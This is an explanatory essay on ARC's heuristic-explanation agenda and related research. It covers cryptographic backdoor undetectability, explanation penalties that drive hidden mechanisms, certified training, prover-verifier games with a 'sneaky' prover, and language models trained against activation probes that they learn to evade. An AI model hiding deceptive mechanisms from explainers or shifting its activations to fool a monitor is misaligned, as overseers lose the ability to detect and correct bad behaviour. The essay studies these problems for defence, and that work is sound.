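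Better tests can distinguish primes from Carmichael numbers, but they are more complex than the Fermat test, and ARC knows of no automatic way to derive them from it. Mathematicians had the Fermat test for many years before they found a robust one in the 1970s. If training produced a network that used the Fermat test, an argument-finder with a similar budget might be unable to tell primes and Carmichael numbers apart. A search for numbers that pass the test and have some property rare among primes could then return mostly Carmichael numbers. Christiano gave perhaps a 20% chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is true and strong enough to rule out tampered sensors.

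The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* states the stepwise hope more precisely as "train and explain", a version of the matching sampling principle. Let T be any training algorithm that turns a random seed s into weights θ. The conjecture is that some explaining algorithm E turns the same seed into an argument π good enough to match sampling, and that E's running time is at most a constant multiple of T's. If E took exactly as long as T, training and explaining a model would cost developers twice as much as training alone, which ARC considers a small expense for avoiding a catastrophe.

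ARC's first serious test on trained weights used a network with one very wide hidden layer, in which gradient descent trains only the second layer. The explanation π consists of large tables of coefficients, which ARC believes a finder can learn in parallel with training. Turning the tables into an estimate requires approximating an infinite sum, and by late 2025 ARC had made substantial progress on this but had not finished. This is encouraging for the hope that a finder can keep up with training step by step, but the test doesn't show whether it could do so if the first layer were also trained.

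### Coincidences and their reasons

The argument-finder can succeed only if an explanation exists. ARC's reason for thinking that one always does comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who asked why mathematicians are confident about statements they can't prove. For example, they believe that every digit appears equally often in the decimal expansion of π. If 11% of the digits turned out to be 3s, they would expect there to be a reason. Gowers's no-coincidence principle generalises this expectation to every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics.

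The reason can be a heuristic argument rather than a proof. For example, mathematicians have one for why primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than primes that leave remainder 1.

ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* proposes a formal version of the principle for reversible circuits. These are built from gates that can each run backwards, so different inputs always give different outputs. A reversible circuit C that takes and returns 3n bits has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

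To see how surprising P is, treat a random circuit as a random shuffling of all the possible strings. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a probability of 2⁻ⁿ of giving an output that does too. The probability that none of them does is about

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and around 1,024 of them should give outputs that also end in ten zeros. The probability of getting none is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits do have property P, but they have structure. For example, a circuit that flips every bit always turns an input ending in zeros into an output ending in ones.

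The conjecture is that there is a fast checking algorithm V that takes a circuit and an advice string, here the argument π. For every circuit with property P, some π of reasonable length makes V accept, while for 99% of random circuits no π does.

Changing 99% to 100% would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists, and ARC, think is false. At 99%, V only has to recognise structure that could lead to P. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the rest. It has about a 37% chance of satisfying P, so V should accept it, even though P will often not hold.

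The evidence so far is thin. In the comments under *A computational no-coincidence principle*, its proponents report that small circuits sampled from those with property P had very obvious structure. They also proved a version about counting triangles in graphs, but consider that setting too simple to be interesting. They add that many theoretical computer scientists think the circuit conjecture is false. A follow-up post, *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, proves that under an extra assumption the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself, so refuting any of those would refute the original.

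One commenter objected that most true statements about simple programs have no explanation shorter than running the program. The reply was that most of those statements aren't surprising enough to need one. If it takes 10 bits to pick out a case, there are 1,024 cases, and around ten of them should have a property that occurs 1% of the time. The principle applies only when a coincidence is too unlikely to expect among that many cases.

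Dávid Matolcsi, a researcher at ARC until January 2025, finds the principle dubious. His most worrying example is the Hadamard conjecture, which holds that for every size divisible by four, there is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect the conjecture to be true, but Matolcsi and his colleagues could find no simple argument for it. ARC is therefore more or less committed to believing either that the conjecture is false or that it is true for a simple reason nobody has found.

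If the no-coincidence principle is right, obfuscation pressure can't produce a mechanism that has no explanation, but it can favour mechanisms whose explanations take a lot of computation to find. The circuit conjecture doesn't rule this out, because it guarantees only that a suitable π exists.

### What a scrambled model can hide

Cryptography shows how hard it can be to find an argument that exists. An indistinguishability obfuscator is an efficient algorithm that rewrites a program without changing what it does. If two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, no efficient algorithm can determine which of them an obfuscated version came from. Cryptographers first studied the idea in 2001, and in 2021 Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed an obfuscator from well-studied assumptions about which problems are hard.

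For example, suppose two models behave identically, but one is trying to help and the other is working out how to appear helpful. An explanation is supposed to reveal this difference, but once the weights are scrambled, no efficient analysis of them can find it. Any method that must work on arbitrary finished weights will therefore fail in the worst case.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied a related question in the form of a game between an attacker and a defender:

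1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f, which labels each input 0 or 1.
2. Chance picks an input x* from the distribution to be the backdoor's trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* that differs from f at x* but on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to tell which.

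The defender gets a full description of the function and can win half the time by guessing. Judging one input at a time is easier than judging a whole model, and earlier work showed that an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient examination of the model alone will detect. The random trigger also helps the defender. If the attacker could choose the trigger x*, either of two functions that differ there could be the backdoored one, so the defender could do no better than guess.

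| Functions the attacker may use | Defender's resources | Can the defender detect the backdoor? |
|---|---|---|
| Any class with VC dimension d | Unlimited time | Almost always if ε is far below 1/d, but not otherwise |
| Any class that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples | Polynomial time | Yes, if ε is small enough |
| Decision trees of polynomial size, with uniformly random inputs | The time to evaluate one tree | Yes, if ε is small enough |
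| All circuits of polynomial size | Polynomial time | No better than guessing, under standard cryptographic assumptions |

The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that a class of functions can label in every possible way. For neural networks, it is similar to the number of parameters. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* argues that ε would probably be small enough in practice, because a model that misbehaved more often would do so during training, and training would correct it.

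With unlimited time, the defender can train new models on small samples of the suspect function's outputs and take a vote of their answers on the input in question. Most of the samples contain no input where f and f* differ, so the vote usually gives f's answer. If the suspect function's answer differs from the vote, the defender flags the input.

This strategy is a poor guide to catching a model that behaves well only during training. Such a model's own computation determines when it misbehaves, so the trigger isn't random. Also, if training produced a deceptive model the first time, training replacements may produce more deceptive models.

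The impossibility result relies on a pseudorandom function, which uses a secret key K to compute bits that look random to anyone without the key. The attacker needs a "puncturable" one, meaning that K can be turned into a second key that works everywhere except at x* and can't be used to work out the missing bit. The original function f is a scrambled program containing K. The backdoored f* is a scrambled program containing the punctured key, with the wrong bit written in at x*.

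A third program has the punctured key and the correct bit at x*. It behaves exactly like f, so after scrambling no efficient defender can distinguish it from f. The third program differs from f* only in that bit, which looks random to anyone who has only the punctured key. So no efficient defender can distinguish f from f* either, even with the whole program and the trigger. The functions differ on a single input out of 2ⁿ, so a defender with unlimited time could have caught the backdoor easily.

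Decision trees are a more hopeful case. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input's bits until it reaches a leaf, which contains the answer. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and ε is 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. A random input reaches any particular leaf at depth 20 or more with probability at most 2⁻²⁰, so it reaches any such leaf less than 0.1% of the time. The depths of the leaves that x* reaches in f and f* must add up to at least 40, because otherwise the trees would differ on too many inputs. So if the leaf in f is at a depth below 20, the leaf in f* must be at a depth above 20. The defender only has to run the tree once and raise the alarm if the leaf's depth is 20 or more.

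Christiano and colleagues call this defence mechanistic because it uses how the tree computes its answer rather than comparing answers on other inputs. ARC hopes for this kind of defence in neural networks, but it is hard to extend even to simple logical formulas. Thomas Read found a formula whose backdoor has a single trigger, although on random inputs every gate receives each possible pattern of inputs at least one time in eight. A defender who checks each gate for unusual behaviour will therefore find nothing. The same formula can be rewritten so that one part is true on only one in 2ⁿ⁻¹ random inputs, which reveals the backdoor. As with the three flags, each part looks normal on its own, and the defender has to find the right way to describe the whole.

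### Watching the weights form

In the construction with the secret key, scrambling protects only the finished program, not the process that produced it. Anyone who had watched the attacker build f* would know K, and could use it to compute the correct bit at x* and compare it with the program's output.

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) plan to run the finder alongside training relies on the finder keeping up with the model. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* proposes that whenever the model learns something new, the finder should add it to π. This could be a scientific fact, such as that a certain compound makes refrigerators work better but damages the ozone layer, or a rule of thumb about which moves to consider in a Go position. If the model later uses what it learned in a harmful plan, the estimator has the same information and can predict the harm.

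A record of training can also be much shorter than the model it describes. AlphaZero, DeepMind's system that learned board games by playing itself, used no outside training data, so in principle the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine all of its weights. Computing the weights from this description takes a long time, so ARC speculates that good advice might also include longer programs that run faster.

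ARC suggests studying a version of the backdoor game in which the defender can see the attacker's computations. ARC says this could "perhaps" make detection feasible in the worst case, but no theorem yet shows that it does. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce anything as precise as a cryptographic obfuscator. The more realistic concern is that weights become obfuscated in the looser sense of being hard to understand, as most trained networks already are to the people who study them.

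The finder has to be present from the start of training, but companies often build new models by further training an old one. As Matolcsi understood it, this could make the plan unworkable, and ARC might have to ask a company to train a new model from scratch.

### When the penalty helps to choose the updates

The stepwise hope concerns updates that training makes because they improve task performance. Whether the finder can describe an update doesn't affect whether training makes it. The finder will miss some structure, but training doesn't tend to build more of the structure that the finder misses.

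An explanation penalty creates that tendency, as in the three-flag example, and the effect can add up. Suppose the finder catches 99% of the mechanisms behind some bad behaviour. Without a penalty, π covers 99% of the behaviour, and the estimate is only 1% too low. A penalty that removes everything in π reduces the behaviour by 99%, which is a real improvement. But the estimate is now zero, and π covers none of the remaining 1%.

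If the task still rewards the behaviour, training will produce replacements for the mechanisms that are removed. Suppose each replacement again has a 1% chance of escaping the finder, and any that escape are never caught. After 69 rounds, half of the original behaviour is back in hidden form, and after 459 rounds, 99% is, even though the finder still catches 99% of new mechanisms.

The result depends heavily on whether the finder rechecks earlier updates. If it catches 10% of the hidden mechanisms in every round, the hidden share settles at about 9%. The actual numbers are unknown, but a finder that records each update only once is clearly much more vulnerable than one that keeps searching.

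The "train and explain" conjecture doesn't remove the problem, because it guarantees a suitable explainer E only after the training algorithm T is fixed. With an explanation penalty, E is part of T, so changing E also changes T. The conjecture would still guarantee an explainer for a model trained against E, but it might be a different one, E′. Putting E′ into the loss would create another training algorithm, which might need yet another explainer. The conjecture doesn't guarantee what developers need, which is an explainer that works for the training run optimising against it.

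The accuracy guarantee is also an average over random seeds and random questions about the model. At every training step, a penalty uses the estimated answer to the same question, such as how often the model will cause a catastrophe, and training pushes that estimate down. An estimator could satisfy this guarantee and still be badly wrong about that question.

*Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), considers one kind of training that selects for misleading weights. In its hypothetical example, an algorithm tries many random settings of θ until it finds one whose average output is, purely by chance, far from what its structure suggests. The weights contain no structure that explains this, but E can observe the search and record in π that θ is an unlucky choice. The estimator then has to accept this without checking it.

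A finder could try something similar with a penalty, since the training record contains evidence of how hard training has pushed on the estimate. If training chose the lowest-scoring of 1,000 equally bad models, and the estimator's errors followed a bell curve, the winning estimate would be about 3.2 standard deviations too low on average. A finder that knew about the selection could add this back. But gradient descent doesn't choose between independent candidates, so the right correction would be much harder to work out.

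The Game of Life argument becomes weaker too. A finder can discover gliders with little compute because they are common. A search that uses about as much compute as running the model once would rarely find a mechanism that operates on one input in a billion. That hardly matters for explaining ordinary behaviour, but a penalty on catastrophes targets rare behaviour, and the mechanisms that survive it are likely to be the ones such a search misses.

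When training penalizes a model based on its explanation, ARC's reply to obfuscation holds only if the argument-finder misses almost nothing, or can find what it missed before training builds on it. An explanation that covers 99% of a model could be very useful for monitoring but still unsafe to train against.

### What the finder can leave unexplained

Matolcsi doubts that the finder could keep up even without a penalty. His main worry is what he calls empirical regularities. The language model GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words appeared together in its training data. The full reason involves American history and isn't in the network, so a sensible explanation would include the pattern as a brute fact. But if the finder can accept brute facts, it might also accept "the model behaves nicely when asked to" as one, and the explanation would then be useless for detecting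 a model that is only pretending to be nice.

A related problem is how the finder should allocate its compute. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. An explanation that connected the two would seem better, so a score for explanation quality might reward the finder for rediscovering Newton's theory. A finder that looks for reasons the model hasn't learned could need far more compute than training did, and might run out before finding anything relevant to deception.

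ARC had hoped that a catastrophe detector could direct the search towards the parts of the model that matter. According to Matolcsi, ARC had no plan for tracing the detector's output back to those parts. He gave the ambitious version of ARC's agenda roughly a 0% chance of working, and understood that his colleagues usually gave it 10–20%.

Christiano replied in 2026, after returning to ARC, that changes to the plan had removed much of the problem. ARC no longer accepts brute facts about computations. It once thought it might have to accept "a queen is worth nine pawns" as a brute fact about a chess-playing network. Now it expects an explanation to predict how much less likely the network is to win after losing its queen, and to be more accurate than an estimate from playing out a set of games. Using a single π for the whole model also removes the need to decide how to allocate the argument-finder's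 effort.

If a finder has limited resources and concentrates them on whatever seems most important, a penalised model can keep its bad behaviour wherever the finder looks less closely. An exhaustive explanation would leave no such place, but it is much harder to produce. Christiano acknowledges that the changes make the agenda look much more ambitious and move the difficulty to its earlier steps.

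Brute facts about the outside world remain, and Christiano proposes preferring simple ones. "Obama follows Barack" takes up a tiny part of a model's parameters. "This model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a learning process that prefers simple facts wouldn't adopt it. The finder still has to choose which facts about the data to learn. Christiano hopes that learning everything needed to predict the model's loss would capture at least everything the model could have learned. ARC hasn't tested this, but Christiano thinks ARC could test it fairly quickly once it can explain networks in purely computational settings.

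*Returning to ARC* divides ARC's prospects into two bets. The first, which it considers very likely to be true, is that all computational phenomena have good explanations. The second is that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it. Mathematicians' success at explaining what they discover is given as a reason for some optimism about the second bet, but the odds are still put at "less than 50-50". *Returning to ARC* also says that ARC is prepared to abandon any method that doesn't scale as well as training does, and that if the agenda is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

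## Are there estimates that a model can lower only by improving?

Evan Hubinger's *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022) calls a tool "robust to training" if it keeps giving correct answers when developers train a model on its output. In his example, a tool finds that a model cares about gold coins, and developers add a term to the loss that rewards the model when the tool finds no such interest. If the tool is robust, the resulting model doesn't care about gold coins, but otherwise it may still care about them without the tool detecting it.

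Hubinger distinguishes this property from three ways of making a model transparent: inspecting the finished model, rewarding the model during training for being easy to understand, and giving it an architecture that is easier to understand. Rewarding transparency only has to keep the tool working, whereas a robust tool also lets developers choose what the tool should find and get a model that matches.

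In 2022 Hubinger described progress on robust tools as "essentially nonexistent". He thought the best approach was to understand each change as gradient descent makes it, to see whether it made the model more transparent or exploited a flaw in the tool. He also expected gradient descent to be easier to guard against than a model that deliberately evades detection, because gradient descent is a simple process that moves in small local steps.

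### A bound that is never too low

One kind of estimate is robust to training by construction. Let L(θ) be the true loss, meaning whatever developers want to keep low, and suppose they can compute a sound bound E(θ), which is never below L(θ) for any setting of the weights. If training reaches weights θ* with E(θ*) ≤ ε, then

L(θ*) ≤ E(θ*) ≤ ε

The proof makes no assumption about how training found θ*, so it holds even if training did nothing except lower E.

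A model can't bring a sound upper bound E below its true loss L, but it can lower E without improving. For example, E could fall from 10 to 5 while L rises from 1 to 4.

A heuristic estimator does not give an upper bound on the loss, because it can err in either direction. Its estimate is E(θ) = L(θ) + e(θ), where L(θ) is the loss and e(θ) is the estimator's error, so a low estimate can come from a low loss or from a large negative error.

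In the three-flag model, the shortcut fires at a true rate of (1 + 3ρ + m)/8. The heuristic estimator sets the three-way term m to 0, while a sound estimator has to allow for the largest value m could take. It can crudely assume m = 1 everywhere, or get a tighter bound from the measured correlation ρ, since m can't exceed 1 + 3ρ or 1 − ρ. Training with a penalty weight of λ = 1.5 gives the following results.

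| Value the estimator uses for m | Where training ends (ρ, m) | Reported rate | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 1 | (0, 1) | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| The largest value that ρ allows | (−1/3, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The crude bound is the heuristic estimate plus a constant 1/8. Adding a constant doesn't change the gradient, so training produces the same hidden mechanism as before, although the developers now see the correct rate. The crude bound also never falls below 1/8, even for a model that never uses the shortcut. Only the tighter bound removes the incentive to hide the mechanism. Soundness keeps the bound from falling below the true rate, but whether training also improves the model depends on how tight the bound is.

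Tight bounds are hard to get when the estimator tracks little information. In the nineteen-flag example, every flag averages 0 and every pair is uncorrelated, so the sum of the flags has mean 0 and variance 19. The one-sided Chebyshev inequality therefore limits the chance that all nineteen are +1 to 19/(19 + 19²), or 1 in 20. No sound estimator that uses only these averages and pairwise correlations can go lower, because the hidden mechanism makes all nineteen +1 at exactly that rate. But if the flags are independent, the bound is about 26,000 times too high, the same factor by which the heuristic estimate was too low under the hidden mechanism.

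### Training image classifiers on a bound

Developers penalised explanations long before anyone proposed heuristic estimators for neural networks. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, explained a classifier by its input gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in each input would alter the prediction. People marked the inputs that should be irrelevant, and the loss penalised large gradients for those inputs. Ross expected this to change the model's behaviour only if the explanations describe that behaviour faithfully. The gradient is exact at the point where it is computed, but a network can be flat there and change sharply a short distance away.

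Certified training replaces the gradient with a bound over a whole region. The usual problem is an image classifier that should give the same answer when someone changes every pixel slightly. The loss of interest is the worst loss over all allowed changes, which is too expensive to compute exactly for large networks. As De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, explains, it lies between two quantities that are easier to compute:

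loss under the best attack found ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ loss computed from bounds

Adversarial training uses the left-hand side. It searches for a harmful change to each image and trains the network to withstand it. The loss on that change is never higher than the true worst-case loss and is often lower, because the search may miss a more harmful change. A low loss therefore doesn't prove that the network is robust. Certified training in its original form uses the right-hand side, which is sound, meaning it is never lower than the true worst-case loss.

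The most common bound comes from interval arithmetic. It replaces each number in the network with a range and carries the ranges forward one layer at a time. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, set out the rules, including a copying step that explains much of the trouble. Take a network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) for x between 0 and 1, where ReLU(x) is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The output is always 0. The interval calculation goes like this:

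1. Copy x, which gives two ranges of [0, 1] and no record that the two values are equal.
2. Apply ReLU to each, which leaves both ranges at [0, 1].
3. Subtract the second range from the first, which gives [0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1].

The range [−1, 1] is sound because it contains the true output, 0, but it is too wide to prove that the output stays below 0.5. If a weight w multiplies both terms, the output is still 0 and the range becomes [−w, w]. A loss that penalises wide ranges will therefore shrink w, even though w has no effect on the network's output.

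This is why training on interval bounds favours networks that are easy to bound. Real networks rely on cancellation, with one path raising an output and another lowering it, but interval arithmetic treats both paths as if they could take their worst-case values at once. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) shows that the bound is exact for a network of two linear layers if and only if all paths from any given input to any given output push that output in the same direction. If a network meets this condition and has ten inputs, ten outputs and no zero weights, its designer can freely choose the direction of only 19 of the 100 overall effects of inputs on outputs.

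Mao and colleagues also measured tightness, the width of the exact range divided by the width of the interval range. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, allowing each pixel's brightness to change by up to 8 steps on a 255-step scale. After adversarial training, tightness was 0.007 and accuracy on unaltered images was 69.3%. After interval training, tightness was 0.977 and accuracy was 42.2%. Interval training made the bound almost exact by removing most of the cancellation, but it also left the network much worse at classifying images.

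A tighter bound isn't always a better training objective. Mao and colleagues report that training with interval bounds, the least precise in use, consistently produces better networks than training with tighter ones. Earlier work attributed this to tighter bounds making the loss much harder to optimise. A more accurate estimator of an explanation penalty could therefore give gradient descent less useful directions.

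### The current cost of a certificate

Newer methods recover some of the lost accuracy. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) first train a teacher network against attacks, then train a student of the same design to match the teacher's answers while keeping its interval bounds small. The table compares the teacher and the student. An image counts as provably robust if a separate program, the verifier, proves that no allowed change makes the network misclassify it.

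| Dataset and largest change per pixel | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Images on which the student is provably robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.3 of the full scale | 99.4% | 98.9% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.7% | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.6% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes), 1/255 | 46.8% | 40.1% | 28.2% |

At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the teacher withstands a strong set of attacks on 42.0% of images, and the student on 36.7%. But the verifier couldn't prove robustness for any of the first ten images it tried on each teacher, with 1,000 seconds per image. Robustness can be proved for the student, but its accuracy is about 20 points lower than the teacher's and its measured robustness is also lower. De Palma found a similar tradeoff on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, where the certified student got 28.2% right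 and its teacher 40.3%.

Careful tuning helps more on some problems than on others. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) raised the provable share on Tiny ImageNet to 30.7% at nearly the same accuracy as Melis and colleagues. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, they found that plain interval training, a 2018 method, still reaches 35.4%, and they concluded that progress on larger changes has stalled.

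Kaulen and colleagues also found that the usual practice of tuning on the test images inflates published results. A proof about one image stays valid however the network was chosen, but the share of provable images in a test set is weaker evidence about new images if developers used that set to choose the network. A bound on how often a language model misbehaves would have the same limit, since it would cover only the specified inputs or input distribution.

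The best current methods no longer train on a sound bound. A typical loss mixes the two sides of De Palma's inequality:

training loss = α × (loss from interval bounds) + (1 − α) × (loss under attack)

Suppose the loss is 0.2 under attack, 1.0 in the true worst case and 3.0 from the bounds. With α = 0.1, the mixture is 0.48, less than half the true worst-case loss. Training on this mixture could in principle reward a network for weaknesses that the attack misses. The guarantee comes from the verifier, which runs after training and contributes no gradient. The bounds in the loss only make the network simple enough for the verifier to succeed.

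Certified training therefore illustrates the sound-bound argument, but on a small scale. The networks in these comparisons have around seven layers, and the property, stability under tiny pixel changes, is easy to write down. Interval arithmetic also has limits that training can't remove. Mirman and colleagues proved that for any ReLU network that classifies just three points on a line, there is some true statement about its robustness that interval arithmetic can't prove. This limit comes from the method of proof, since a network with one hidden layer can classify such points with complete robustness.

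### Rewarding answers that a checker can follow

Other methods leave the mechanism alone and make the model's output easier to check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) describes one such method, which OpenAI tested on grade-school maths problems. A small verifier model learns to predict whether a written solution is correct. A larger model, the prover, then trains to write solutions that the verifier accepts, earning reward for correct ones in its "helpful" role and for wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. The verifier retrains on solutions from both roles, and the process repeats.

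Over the rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also got better at checking the helpful prover's solutions and worse at checking the sneaky prover's. Training for correct answers alone had made solutions harder to follow. The game improved legibility, but the legible model was less accurate than one trained only to be correct. The verifier's training relied on known answers, which developers won't have for problems nobody can solve.

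None of this is a guarantee, because a trained verifier can accept wrong answers and reject right ones. A proof checker would be a sound verifier, since it never accepts an invalid proof. The sneaky prover has the same role as the attack in adversarial training. It exposes some of the verifier's blind spots when it succeeds, but others may remain even when it fails.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the loss of accuracy by splitting the job between two models. One solves the problem and stays fixed. The other, the translator, learns to rewrite the solution in a form that the verifier can check. In theory, at the game's equilibria the translator's output is faithful to the original solution and easy to check, though a real training run may not reach an equilibrium. In experiments, training was stable and legibility improved without harming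 accuracy, but the improvement in legibility was judged qualitatively and has yet to be measured precisely with human readers.

If the solver is fixed, training on the verifier's score can't change how it works, which removes one route to obfuscation, but the translator can still learn to exploit the verifier. Faithfulness here means that the translation matches the solver's written solution. A solution that anyone can check is good evidence that the answer is right, however the model reached it, but it doesn't show what the model would do on a different input.

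### Building the limits into the network

A constraint on the architecture holds for every setting of the weights, so training can't get around it. For example, some networks are designed so that their output can never change by more than their input does. This bound follows from the design, so the network doesn't have to be trained to be easy to bound. In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, a network of this kind called SortNet is provably robust on 40.4% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, more than any ReLU network. On Tiny ImageNet, SortNet has an accuracy of 25.7% and is provably robust on 18.2% of images, ten points below their own method.

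In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each unit normally connects to thousands of others. In 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI imposed a structural limit by training weight-sparse transformers. Nearly all the weights in these models are zero, so each unit has only a few connections. The researchers then removed every part that a simple task didn't need. The remaining circuits were small, and their units often matched recognisable concepts.

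The number of connections is guaranteed, but readable circuits have been observed only on simple, hand-picked tasks. Sparser models were less capable at a given size. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers could not yet keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Sparsity doesn't rule out hidden mechanisms either. The three-flag trick needs only a unit that computes c = a × b, which takes very few connections. But an argument-finder has much less to search in a sparse model, since a unit that reads four others has 15 combinations of inputs to track. A mechanism could still spread over many such units, and the finder would have to follow it through all of them.

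### What "adversarially robust" would have to mean

The Alignment Research Center wants the estimator that it trains models against to be "adversarially robust", but it doesn't define the phrase. A sound bound would be enough, but ARC doesn't expect useful ones for large networks. Accuracy on average would be too little. A definition between the two could require that, for some modest factor K and some tiny δ,

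L(θ) ≤ K × E(θ, π) + δ

for every θ that training can reach with its available compute, even when E is part of the loss. Here π is the argument that the finder produced during that same run. A sound bound has K = 1 and δ = 0 for all weights whatsoever. An ordinary heuristic may satisfy the inequality for typical weights and then fail for the weights that a penalty selects. In the nineteen-flag example, K would have to be about 26,000 unless δ were large enough to cover the shortcut.

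With K = 100, developers would have to lower the estimate to 10⁻¹⁴ to be sure that catastrophes happen less than about once in 10¹² inputs. No estimate could rule out a rate smaller than δ, so δ has to be far below the rate they care about.

The inequality limits only underestimates, so an estimator that returns 1 for every model satisfies it. A useful estimator must also give low estimates for some models that are both safe and capable. Meeting both requirements can be hard. In certified training, the networks with low bounds were much worse at their task.

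The requirement is weaker than soundness if it applies only to weights that training can reach, because it can then leave out cryptographically scrambled models. An efficient estimator could avoid giving low estimates to harmful scrambled models only by giving high estimates to harmless ones too.

ARC proposes turning a worst case into an average case. Trained weights are extremely unusual among random weights, but they may be typical of some narrower distribution that π describes. An estimator that is accurate on average over that distribution should then be accurate for the trained model. But training with an explanation penalty also selects among the weights in that distribution, so π would have to describe that selection too. ARC says it doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of identifying structure and using it to correct an estimate. It says good toy examples would be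 "a huge win" and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

Researchers could look for counterexamples by training a model to lower E while rewarding it for keeping L high. Each success would set a minimum for K or δ, but a failure might only mean that the search was too weak. Hubinger suggested a similar small experiment on attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words. It uses a metric that identifies heads that copy text. Researchers would train a small model until the metric classifies every head as a copying head, then check whether the model relies only on copying or has found other ways to do the rest of its computation.

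## What happened when models were trained against probes of their activations?

Nobody has trained a language model against a heuristic estimator, because no estimator can yet explain one. The nearest thing researchers have tried is training against a probe that reads a property such as dishonesty from the model's activations. A linear probe computes

z = w · h + b

where h is the list of activations at one layer for one piece of text, and w and b are numbers fitted to labelled examples. If z is positive, the probe flags the property.

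Like an explanation objective, a probe uses the model's internals to compute a score for bad behaviour. Developers can include that score in the loss, use it as a reward, or keep it out of training.

A probe's score and an argument's score measure different things. A probe detects a feature that accompanies the property, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that it can be perfectly accurate even if the model doesn't use that feature. For example, the lie detector that Cundy and Gleave trained relies partly on how an answer is phrased, so unusual wording can make it misclassify the answer. An argument is supposed to account for the computation that produces the output, so a good one would depend on the wording only if the lie did.

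Probes are therefore a stand-in for arguments that is biased in both directions. They probably make evasion look easier than it would be against a good argument, since a model only has to change a correlate of what the probe is meant to detect. They also make repair look easier, because refitting a probe takes only about a thousand labelled examples.

Most of these studies grade a probe by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random bad example above a random good one. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold above which the probe flags an example, so a probe can have an AUROC near 1 and still flag nothing if its threshold is too high.

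### Frozen and refreshed probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested whether refitting the probe during training makes a difference. The models were Mistral 7B Instruct and a copy of Llama 3 8B Instruct without its refusal behaviour, both of which readily answer harmful requests. The researchers fitted a probe at layer 19 to 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers. At each of 50 steps, the model wrote answers, the probe scored every token, and the score was backpropagated to update the model's weights. A second term in the loss kept the model's outputs on ordinary instructions close to those of the original model.

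The probe's loss for each token was max(0, 1 + z), which is zero once z falls below −1. With a frozen probe, this loss went to zero, but the harmfulness of the answers stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The activations for harmful and harmless answers had shifted in the same direction, until even the harmful ones were on the safe side of the probe's boundary. The two groups were still as far apart as before, and a new linear probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.88 on Mistral and 0.90 on Llama, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training.

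Refitting the probe after every step made this shift useless, and the answers became much less harmful. When Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reran the method in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, harmfulness fell from 0.70 to 0.16 on Mistral and from 0.71 to 0.19 on Llama, and the models kept at least 95% of their general ability. In the original experiments, the probe's direction rotated by up to 90 degrees during training as it was refitted to the changing model. Fitting a new probe from scratch each time worked about as well as updating the old one.

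The same method made Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, more honest. Its honesty score measured how often its answers under pressure agreed with beliefs it had stated elsewhere. The score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe per layer and to 0.75 with several, without reducing its general ability.

The frozen probe failed even though nothing in training rewarded harmful answers. In the three-flag model, hiding the shortcut scored best because the shortcut still earned task reward. In this experiment, the harmful behaviour survived because shifting the activations brought the loss to zero before the behaviour had to change. This is a weaker pressure towards obfuscation, and refreshing the probe was enough to counter it. The experiment doesn't show whether refreshing would also work if harmful answers earned a reward.

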